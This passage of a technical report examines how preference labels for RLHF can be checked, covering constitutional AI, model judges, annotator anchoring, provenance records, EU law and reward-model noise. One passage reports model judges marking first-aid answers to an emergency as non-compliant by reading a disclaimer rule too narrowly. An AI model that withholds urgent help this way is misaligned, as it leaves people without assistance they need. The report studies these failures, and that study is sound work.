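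| Model labels, people audit a sample | The developer, who chose the model and the permitted error rate | A rerun of the model; a fresh random sample | Mistakes that the auditors share |
| Model labels from written principles | The developer, through whoever approved the principles and the model | The principles, instructions and model version; a rerun | Labels that follow the wording but defeat its purpose |

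In the first two arrangements, the record contains a person's name. That means little if the person had ten seconds per item, so an inspector would also want to know how much time annotators had and how often they changed anything.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also flagged bugs that did not exist, which could mislead people into mistakes. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and flagged fewer false ones.

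### Labels from a written constitution

The fourth arrangement goes back to Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to be harmless using a short list of principles, the "constitution", instead of human labels for harm. The method has two stages:

1. A model already trained to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It criticises each answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
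2. The fine-tuned model gives two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both, together with a principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still wrote the principles, and human annotators still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Because each label is a probability, it can record a slight preference that a binary choice would lose. A label of 0.8 for A corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The 0.8 is the model's confidence, not the share of people who would prefer A. When Bai and colleagues had the labelling model reason step by step first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The largest reward gap within that range is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An inspector would need to know about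 this limit because it affects how strongly every label counts.

Other developers now use similar methods. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training in which a judge model reads the relevant safety policy and scores answers against it. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses a newer, much longer constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Outsiders still don't know what share of the comparisons comes from people.

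### The labelling model as a development tool

Functional safety engineers already assess software tools, such as compilers, that help to build a system without being part of it. They work out what the tool could get wrong and whether a later step would catch it. IEC 61508 divides these tools into three classes.

| Class | What the tool can do | An equivalent in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output can't contribute to the system's executable code or data | A word processor used to write the guideline |
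| T2 | It supports testing or verification, so its errors can leave a defect undiscovered but can't create one | A model that searches finished labels for mistakes |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or data | A model whose labels go into the training data |

For T2 and T3 tools, the standard requires an assessment of how much the project relies on the tool and how the tool might fail. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler's supplier can provide this evidence because the programming language has a written definition. A labelling model's closest equivalent to a specification is the guideline, and a guideline such as "prefer the more helpful response" gives the developer very little to test against.

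The class can depend on how people use the tool. A critic looks like T2 because a person makes the decision. But if annotators nearly always adopt its verdict, its mistakes reach the training data, and the developer should treat it as T3.

ISO 26262 rates a tool on whether its malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and on how likely a later step is to prevent or find that error. Together, the two ratings give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI development, with separate parts for development frameworks and for tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, as well as principles for data-driven training and evaluation. A labelling model fits best among the tools, though it is also a product of data-driven training.

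Applied to preference labels, the same analysis might begin like this:

| What the labelling model could get wrong | A later step that might catch it | Why that step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers whichever response comes first | Relabelling with the order reversed | The developer tests only easy pairs |
| It prefers responses from its own family of models | A judge from another company | Both judges like the same style |
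| It follows a principle's wording against its purpose | People reading a random sample of labels | They compare the labels only with the wording |
| It overlooks a rare danger | Experts relabelling a sample on that subject | The sample contains too few dangerous responses |
| Its supplier changes the model | Rerunning a fixed set of items before each batch | The set has none of the items affected by the change |

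Some evidence supports the second row. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored its own answers slightly higher when judging them against its own company's specification.

If the same model also labelled the test set, the test would miss all of these errors, as it would with human annotators. Engineers call this a common cause failure because a single fault affects both the product and the check.

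### Models are easier to retest than people

Confidence in a tool comes largely from testing it, and models are easier to test than people. A developer can log the model version, instructions, input and output for every label, then run the same items again. With random sampling turned off, the labels should be the same, apart from small variations in some hosted services. The first answer won't influence the second, as it might with a person who remembers it. A developer can also change one feature of the input at a time and see which labels change. For example, they might reverse the order of the responses or add a polite sentence to one of them.

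Models are also cheap. *SpecEval* reports judging costs of $24.76, or less than a cent per judgement. A developer that rewrites a rule can afford to relabel the whole dataset at that price.

An independent inspector can repeat the labelling only with access to the same model. If the supplier withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the labels, so a developer may prefer an open-weight model that it can archive. Repeatable labels can still be wrong. The models that applied the VERA-MH suicide-risk rubric were highly consistent but missed some of the harmful cases clinicians had identified.

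### Do suggested labels sway annotators?

When a model suggests labels, protection against its mistakes depends on people noticing them. People's judgements stay close to a value they have just seen, which psychologists call the anchoring effect. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested for this effect among students who were not experts. It checked whether the students accepted more suggestions as the work went on, which could be a sign of growing trust in the model, and whether they accepted wrong suggestions. The students corrected many of the wrong labels, and the paper concluded that they seemed less prone to accept such errors.

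*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, in which a language model's suggestions shifted people's answers towards the model's. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and the annotators were crowd workers, who may be particularly easy to influence. Specialists might reject more suggestions, but the experiment did not test this.

The two results may be compatible. Annotators can reject a suggestion that is plainly wrong, but they have little reason to reject a defensible one, and many preference comparisons have several defensible answers.

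Anchoring also makes the model look better than it is, because annotators' answers move towards the labels being tested. If a model matches annotators' unaided choices on 60% of items, and annotators accept half of the suggestions they would otherwise have disagreed with, its measured accuracy rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed.

A developer can measure how a model's suggestions affect annotators' labels by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of the items and comparing those labels with the rest. It can also add some suggestions it knows are wrong, much like gold items, and count how many of them annotators accept. Labels for testing the model should come from people who never saw its suggestions.

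### Model judges compared with people

*SpecEval* used models throughout its audit of how well chatbots follow their developers' published specifications. One model wrote test prompts for each statement in a specification, another answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. In the main results, each company's model judged its own answers against that company's specification. The researchers see this as a minimum standard, since a model should satisfy its developer's rules at least by its own judgement.

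Researchers hired three annotators through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to label 60 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, and compared their labels with those of three model judges.

| | Average Cohen's kappa with the other two people | Average Cohen's kappa with the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers emphasise that each person agreed with the models at least as well as with the other people. But the people hardly agreed with each other beyond chance, so this is a very weak test of the models. The researchers attribute the low agreement values to most responses complying with the specification. That is plausible, but it also means that the 60 responses included few violations on which to test the judges.

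*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Experts with psychiatric training rated ten responses to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations on seven attributes. For each conversation, one response came from a person and nine came from models, and rating all ten took 5 to 10 minutes. Four model judges then rated the same responses on the same attributes, using a scale from 1 to 5.

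The researchers calculated two versions of the ICC, both of which exclude each judge's ratings of its own responses. The consistency version ignores a constant difference in strictness between the judge and the experts, while the absolute version counts it as disagreement. The ranges below show the lowest and highest values among the four judges.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Experts' average scores for the nine models |
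|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

Badawi and colleagues classify guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety as cognitive attributes, so the judges did well on only two of the four. The judges were also lenient, scoring empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did and safety 0.12 to 0.25 points higher. The researchers conclude that nobody can yet automate safety ratings reliably.

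The researchers averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before comparing them. The high ICC values therefore show that a judge can distinguish better chatbots from worse ones, but not that the judge's label for any one response is right.

The low values for safety are also hard to interpret, because the nine chatbots' average safety scores differed by only half a point and the ICC tends to be low when there is little variation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 95% confidence interval on safety ran from 0.08 to 0.87. The study therefore gives developers no reason to rely on these judges to assess safety, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous responses the judges would miss.

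### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

In one *SpecEval* prompt, a user says that a friend has swallowed water and is unconscious beside a pool, nobody there knows CPR, and an ambulance is on its way. Three chatbots explained what to do. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all marked the three answers as non-compliant, because the specification calls for a disclaimer and generic advice in dangerous situations. The same passage also requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm. *SpecEval* attributes the verdicts to the passage's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. Preference labels based on such verdicts would favour a response that withheld first aid.

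This mistake was harder to find because the judges all agreed. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same web text, and sometimes on each other's outputs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how similar models' preferences can be, using comparisons their students had labelled. They counted the response whose text a model could predict more easily as the one it preferred. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for nearly every pair of models, and 0.75 for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies. The students' kappa was 0.43. Instruction-tuned models also agreed more with their own untuned versions than with people. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and agreement with people rose with size, so the gap may be narrower for larger models.

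High agreement between models can be misleading, because models that make the same mistakes agree more often without being more accurate. For example, two models might each label 80% of items correctly, with two possible labels per item. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of items, and about 6% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they instead agree on 96% of items with the same accuracy, both are wrong on 18% of all items, and about 19% of the agreed labels are wrong.

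Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When the model judges in the stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec gave different verdicts, researchers could often trace the conflict to an unclear passage in the spec. A developer can send the items that models disagree on to people, as long as it also sends a random sample of the items they agree on.

### When can a model replace an annotator?

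Developers often want to know whether a particular model is good enough to take the place of one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the one left out, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
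2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose a clinician and a model each label 100 comparisons. The model matches the other clinicians better on 15, the clinician does on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 80% and the clinician's is 85%. The model passes with a margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007) but fails with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20).

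Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They say it allows for the cost and effort of human labelling, but it also makes the test most lenient where the work needs the most expertise. A developer labelling answers about medicine doses should instead base the margin on the harm that wrong labels could cause.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference data, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

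The test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens with preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by ignoring who gave each label. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by significantly less than 10% (at the 5% significance level).

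In the MultiPref preference data, alpha for people alone was 0.28, so disagreement (1 − alpha) could rise from 0.72 to about 0.79. Labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while labels from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test with the default prompting method. That rose to 95 when each model used its best method for each dataset, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

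A model can pass for annotators as a whole but fail for some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A failure can mean either that the model fits a group poorly or that the data are too uncertain to tell.

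Both tests take people as the standard. A model that always gave the majority's label would get a perfect score on the measure that Calderon and colleagues use to compare judges, even on items where the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random also began to pass once agreement among the human annotators (alpha) fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

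### Correcting a model's labels with a small human sample

Even a model that fails these tests can save work if the developer measures its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. A model labels a large dataset, people label a small random sample of it, and the developer combines the two:

corrected estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

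A developer might use this method to estimate how many of 100,000 responses contain dangerous medical advice. A model flags 6% of them. Clinicians then label a random 1,000 and find that the model missed 24 dangerous responses and wrongly flagged 9 safe ones. The correction is (24 − 9) / 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 6% to 7.5%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.4% to 8.6%. With the clinicians' 1,000 labels alone, it would run from about 5.9% to 9.1%, and the clinicians would have to label nearly 2,100 responses to match the narrower interval. How much labeling they avoid depends on how often the model is right. If the model's labels were unrelated to the clinicians', the basic formula would give a wider interval than the clinicians' labels alone.

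As in acceptance sampling, the sample must be random. If clinicians checked mainly the responses for which the model's confidence seemed low, the developer would have to reweight the results.

The method corrects the estimate but not the individual labels. In this example, about 3,300 of the model's 100,000 labels (3.3%) are wrong, and the developer can identify only those in the sample. A reward model trained on the full set would still learn from the other errors.

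When the labels record general preferences, the people who label the sample must also represent the population whose views the developer wants to estimate. If contractors label the sample, it would correct the model towards the contractors' preferences rather than the users'.

Prediction-powered inference also treats the human labels as true. If another 2% of the responses recommended a dangerous combination of drugs that neither the model nor the clinicians recognised, the true rate would be 9.5%. But the human and model labels for those responses would be the same, so they would add nothing to the correction. The developer would still report 7.5%, with an interval that excludes the true rate.

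## What records would let an outsider check the labels?

Recalculating agreement, estimating an annotator's reliability and correcting a model's labels all require records kept during the labelling. An outsider can label the text again a year later, but can't recover a vote the developer deleted or find out which version of the guideline an annotator used if nobody recorded it.

### Tracing one label backwards

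An outsider who wants to check the comparison in which the three plain sentences about the blue sky beat the longer answer will find only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one in the training file. *Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts* (Schlegel and Sattler, 2022) surveys 64 systems for storing the data, labels and models that a machine-learning project produces, and distinguishes lineage from provenance. Lineage shows which inputs led to which outputs, so it would connect a trained model to this comparison. Provenance also shows what happened in between, for example that two of three annotators chose the short answer and the developer kept the majority's choice.

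EASA already expects a trail from each dataset back to its source in aviation. For a preference label, the trail would need roughly these records, starting from the trained model:

| Record | Check that it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Training run and dataset version | Confirm that training used this label; find every model that a faulty batch affected |
| Rule for combining votes, and a list of removed items | Work out the final label again from the votes |
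| Individual votes, with their strength | Calculate agreement before any filtering |
| Adjudication notes | See who settled a dispute and which rule they applied |
| Source of each vote | Separate people's choices from a model's |
| Annotator's pseudonym | Find errors that come from one person; give that person the same item again |
| Qualification record | Confirm that the annotator had passed the required test by that date |
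| Guideline version | Compare the label with the rules in force at the time |
| Time and duration | Find implausibly fast work |
| Order on the screen | Test whether annotators favoured one position |
| Both responses and the model versions that wrote them | Label the pair again; see how closely the responses resemble the current model's |
| Prompt and its author | Check coverage; see whether annotators judged answers to their own questions |

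Software can log most of these records automatically. The order of the responses on the screen is easy to overlook, but it could help explain an imbalance in MultiPref. When Huang and colleagues took a plain vote on its 10,461 pairs, the response stored as A won 6,225 and the response stored as B won 2,952. Annotators may have favoured one position, or the stronger models may usually have been stored as A. An outsider with the model names and the order on the screen could find out by comparing how often the same model won from each side. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two explanations for a much smaller imbalance in NVIDIA's latest preference dataset.

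Pseudonyms show whether errors are spread out or concentrated. If 100 annotators label 100 comparisons each and 2% of the labels are wrong, the 200 errors could be two from each person, or they could all come from two people who were wrong every time. In the second case, pseudonyms would let the developer fix the problem by relabelling those two people's 200 comparisons instead of searching all 10,000.

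MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators by pseudonym, which allowed *RE-PO* (2025) to estimate each one's reliability. It found that most were reliable, and its method gives less weight to the votes of the less reliable minority. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues had only positions in a list to go by, and the scores for the six positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Each position probably mixes the work of many annotators, so the developer can't tell from a low score whom to retrain.

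Individual votes can also be useful for training. *ResponseRank* describes a method that teaches a reward model which preferences are stronger. One measure of strength is how much annotators agree, which can't be recovered if a developer keeps only the majority's choice. When the method used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a standard test than one with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Annotators' own statements of strength added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

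Response times did not help in the same experiment, possibly because MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions about each pair. An outsider can still use response times to spot someone who answered in two seconds, but may learn little from them about how sure a careful annotator was.

The source of each vote matters because datasets now mix human and model labels. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, reports that MultiPref also has labels from GPT-4, and that a mix with about 37% human labels trained a better reward model than human labels alone. The prompt's author matters too. Lambert considers it an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. If records included each prompt's author, an outsider could compare judgements by prompt authors with those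 by other people.

### Datasheets, lifecycle documents and rubrics

The best-known format for describing a dataset is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. It lists questions about why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. Several of these suit preference data well: who did the work and for what pay, what errors the creators know of, and whether they saved the raw data. An honest answer to the last question would show whether the individual votes still exist.

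Datasheets are still commonly recommended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to a registry without one. But Gebru and colleagues, who designed datasheets, explicitly did not intend them to track provenance or versions, or to serve as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains. It is therefore better for a safety engineer to treat what a datasheet says about labels as claims to check than as evidence.

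*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the idea of a work product. It models a dataset's lifecycle on software engineering, with five documents that each have a named owner. A requirements specification sets out what data the project needs and why, and a design document explains how the team will meet those requirements. The team keeps an implementation diary during collection and labelling. A testing report compares the data with the requirements, and a maintenance plan covers how to correct errors later.

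For the blue-sky comparison, the requirements might call for answers suited to children, and the design might specify three annotators and a majority vote. Keeping the two separate lets an inspector ask whether a majority vote was a good way to meet the requirement. Logs can usually show what the team did, so the diary, like the comments in a computer program, is mainly for explaining why, for instance why the team threw away the second weekly batch.

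Hutchinson and colleagues want tests of data to end in a pass or a fail, and they point out that when the result is hard to decide, the requirement may be unclear. "Annotators shall choose the more helpful response" is a good example of an unclear requirement. They also want adversarial tests, which look for ways the data could cause harm even if it meets every requirement. For example, the data might meet the requirement about children's answers while the same preference for brevity removes warnings from medical answers.

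Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest storing information about a label's origin in the dataset itself, much as a digital photograph contains the date and camera settings. Each label would then have its own record instead of only a general description. Their model is clinical research, where data should be attributable, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. For preference data, a pseudonym would make a label attributable, and the unfiltered votes would be the original. The proposal is demanding, and they acknowledge that its costs and benefits need more study.

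*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) argues that datasheets only describe datasets. Their questions are open-ended and have no scoring criteria, so a vague answer counts as much as a precise one. The paper proposes DataRubrics, which classifies a dataset on ten dimensions, including its annotators, guidelines and quality assurance. Whoever applies the rubric must give a reason for each classification and cite the passage that supports it. A language model can also apply the rubric, which would help conferences that receive thousands of papers.

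The criticism of datasheets is fair, but it also applies to DataRubrics, which classifies what a paper reports about its labels. If a paper describes a thorough expert review, DataRubrics classifies the dataset accordingly, even if the experts approved bad labels. Applying the rubric is also a labelling task, and people make errors doing it. Experts used it on 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a second expert checked each one. When the researchers then re-examined 100 of these annotations with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing labels written by people with labels generated by models, a distinction that matters a great deal for preference data.

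| | Datasheet | Hutchinson and colleagues' documents | DataRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Help creators reflect and users choose a dataset | Make each decision traceable to an owner | Help reviewers compare datasets |
| What it describes | The whole dataset | Each stage of the work, and potentially each label | The dataset as a paper presents it |
| Can the data fail? | No | Yes, if the requirements are measurable | No, though gaps become visible |
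| What an outsider still needs | Records behind the answers | Access to the documents and the data | The labels and the votes |

A developer could use all three, but only Hutchinson and colleagues' documents start from requirements, as a safety lifecycle does.

### What developers have published

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most of the large public datasets were released on their own. They show what a developer can disclose, but not what the makers of the leading chatbots have kept.

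HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 preference pairs judged by more than 6,400 annotators. Wang and colleagues publish the annotation guidelines and name the two companies that supplied the annotators, Scale AI and Translated. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair, but according to NVIDIA the dataset contains at most three individual votes per pair. The team filtered the votes as it had for HelpSteer2-Preference, so an outsider can reproduce the published kappa of 0.89 but can't calculate agreement among the unfiltered votes.

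Naming the vendors revealed that Scale AI's annotators usually called one response clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's prompts, which were not in English, were easier and produced more similar answers. An outsider would need the vendors' training materials, or a set of prompts that both had labelled, to decide between these explanations.

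*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives more detail about the people. Its Community Alignment dataset has labels from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The paper includes their exact instructions and reports that the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. An outsider can use these two numbers to check whether a few people dominate the data. At least 1,802 annotators completed 26 or more conversations, for a total of at least 46,852, so the busiest annotator contributed at most about 0.5% of the dataset's conversations.

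Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users by showing them two answers in a chatbot and asking which is better. Lambert notes that some companies use these choices for training and others only for evaluation. These users haven't passed a test or read any guidelines, so most of the records in the first table would not exist for them. A developer that mixes their choices with paid annotators' labels should at least record which group each label came from.

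### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and separate duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage data preparation, including annotation and labelling. The technical documentation listed in Annex IV includes datasheets on the training data, covering where the data came from, how the provider selected it and, where relevant, the labelling procedures.

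These provisions would give an inspector records to examine, but they don't set a minimum level of agreement or a maximum error rate. Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible in view of the system's purpose. That is reasonable for a label such as "pedestrian", but the provider would first have to explain what counts as an error in a preference between two polite answers.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the AI Act's high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that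 the amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly adjusts deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, including the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it. For these duties, the adopted text does not single out labelling the way Annex IV does. A provider could probably describe millions of preference comparisons in a few lines, without reporting how much its annotators agreed or how it chose them.

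The two sets of duties also leave a practical gap. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model, the company must document the high-risk system, but the records of how annotators shaped the model's answers are with the model's developer or with a labelling vendor the company has never dealt with.

### Privacy, trade secrets and contracts

Someone who knows a pseudonymous annotator's country, profession and working hours may be able to identify them, especially if the dataset also contains their written reasons. The Scale AI spreadsheets that marked named workers as "cheating" show how damaging identifiable records can be. Hutchinson and colleagues note that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset after its owner has shared it, so a developer could not fully honour a later request to remove someone's data.

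This is a good reason not to publish everything, but the developer can still keep the records. The vendor could hold the key that links pseudonyms to names, an auditor could see the pseudonymous votes, and the public could see totals. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly recommend repositories with different levels of access. Orrick reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. That may help a developer compare labels from different ethnic groups of annotators, though it wouldn't justify publishing anyone's ethnicity.

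Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet might release proprietary information by accident. The concern is strongest for the comparisons, since a competitor could train on data that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It is much weaker for summary figures. A safety engineer would learn a good deal from the level of annotator agreement before filtering and the share of labels the developer discarded, and a rival would gain little from either.

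Contracts can block disclosure even when the developer is willing. Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data openly. A developer has the most influence before it signs. It can then ask for the right to show the data to an auditor and require the vendor to deliver annotator pseudonyms, individual votes and qualification dates with every batch. If it asks two years later, the vendor may no longer have those records.

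An auditor with confidential access could choose 300 labels at random from the training file and try to trace each back to its votes, guideline and annotator. As in acceptance sampling, 300 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one incomplete trail if 1% of the labels have one. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could pick labels with tidy records. The developer could also tidy the records once it knew an audit was coming, but the changes could be detected if it had published a cryptographic hash of the records when training started. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the code. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents of the records. It would show only that they hadn't changed, so the log of the training run would also have to include a hash of the training file to identify the file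 used.

If a developer refuses to share votes or information about its annotators, an auditor can still have qualified people relabel a random sample. The relabelers need the prompts, both responses and the guideline, but should not see the original choices. Comparing their choices with the originals would show how often careful people following the same rules choose differently. Relabeling would not reveal whether the original annotators copied a language model's choices or whether the developer deleted inconvenient votes.

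Such a check costs little compared with the data. If three experts each spent ten minutes on each of 300 comparisons and earned $90 an hour, the top rate for Community Alignment, the work would cost $13,500. That is less than 3% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the cost of a smaller preference-data contract.

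## Does good evidence about labels carry over to the trained model?

Relabelling a random sample of comparisons can show that a dataset is good, but users interact with the model trained on it. The conclusion of the AMLAS data argument is only that the data make a safe model possible. A developer who wants to use labels as evidence of safe behaviour also has to argue that training on them produced a safe model.

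### From a correct label to a safe answer

Meeting the earlier one-in-a-thousand limit on preferences for wrong medicine doses makes a chatbot safer only if five claims are true.

| Claim | What it means for medicine doses | What annotation evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| The labels meet their requirements | Annotators almost never preferred a wrong dose | A great deal: pharmacists can relabel a random sample |
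| The requirements capture the hazard | Wrong doses are the main way the chatbot's advice could poison someone | A little: experts can review the guideline, but labels can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed |
| The reward model learns the labels and generalises | It gives wrong doses lower scores, even for drugs that are not in the dataset | Something, if the developer holds back comparisons for testing |
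| The trained model improves on the intended quality | It gives correct doses, not just answers that look careful | Nothing directly |
| Deployment resembles the labelled cases | Users ask about similar drugs, in similar languages | Something, if the developer compares coverage records with real use |

The argument is only as strong as its weakest claim. If a reviewer is 99% sure of the labels but only 60% sure that training improved the doses, the argument supports at most 60% confidence in the conclusion, and relabelling another thousand comparisons would not raise that limit.

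### Why labels are stronger evidence for a pedestrian detector

An annotator who draws a box around a pedestrian records the output the detector should produce. An engineer can compare the detector's box directly with the annotator's on any labelled image, and there is no reward model between the label and the detector. The detector still has to generalise to new streets.

A preference label compares two answers, and the trained model writes new ones that no annotator has seen. Reinforcement learning also favours answers that the reward model scores highly, even when the score is too high. Training a pedestrian detector has no such effect, because the detector's outputs don't affect which images it receives. Demonstrations are closer to a pedestrian detector's labels, because each one contains an acceptable output.

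Preference labels may also contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset are noisy, though some of this "noise" probably reflects differences in taste.

### Label evidence in Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a fault in the data can lead to an accident. Limits in the training data cause an insufficiency in the model, such as poor generalisation. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, turn the insufficiency into a wrong output. The wrong output becomes a safety failure only if it gets past later processing, such as a comparison with radar data.

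Burton uses this chain to sort safety evidence into four categories. The last column below is an illustration for a chatbot.

| Category of evidence | Pedestrian detector | Chatbot that answers questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Share of test scenes in which it misses a pedestrian | Share of test conversations that contain a dangerous dose |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Whether errors cluster in bad light | Whether the reward model overrates confident answers |
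| Measures during operation | A check against another sensor | A filter that compares doses with a reference list |
| Measures during design | Criteria for the training data | Guidelines, annotator tests and relabelled samples |

Nearly all the evidence about labels belongs in the last row. In Burton's scheme, developers have to validate design measures with the evidence in the first two rows, so a well-checked dataset is a reason to expect fewer failures but can't confirm that there are fewer. Burton developed the scheme for supervised learning and expects engineers could adapt it to reinforcement learning. RLHF would need an extra link, because an insufficiency in the reward model becomes part of the target for training another model.

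### How many wrong labels can a reward model tolerate?

Reward models can tolerate a surprising number of random label errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of comparisons from four public datasets. They measured accuracy as how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher. Models trained on the altered data kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55%, which is only 5 points above guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a smaller loss on RewardBench, where corrupting 25% of the training labels lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%.

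Random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If annotators prefer Response A 70% of the time and a developer swaps 30% of the labels, A still wins

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

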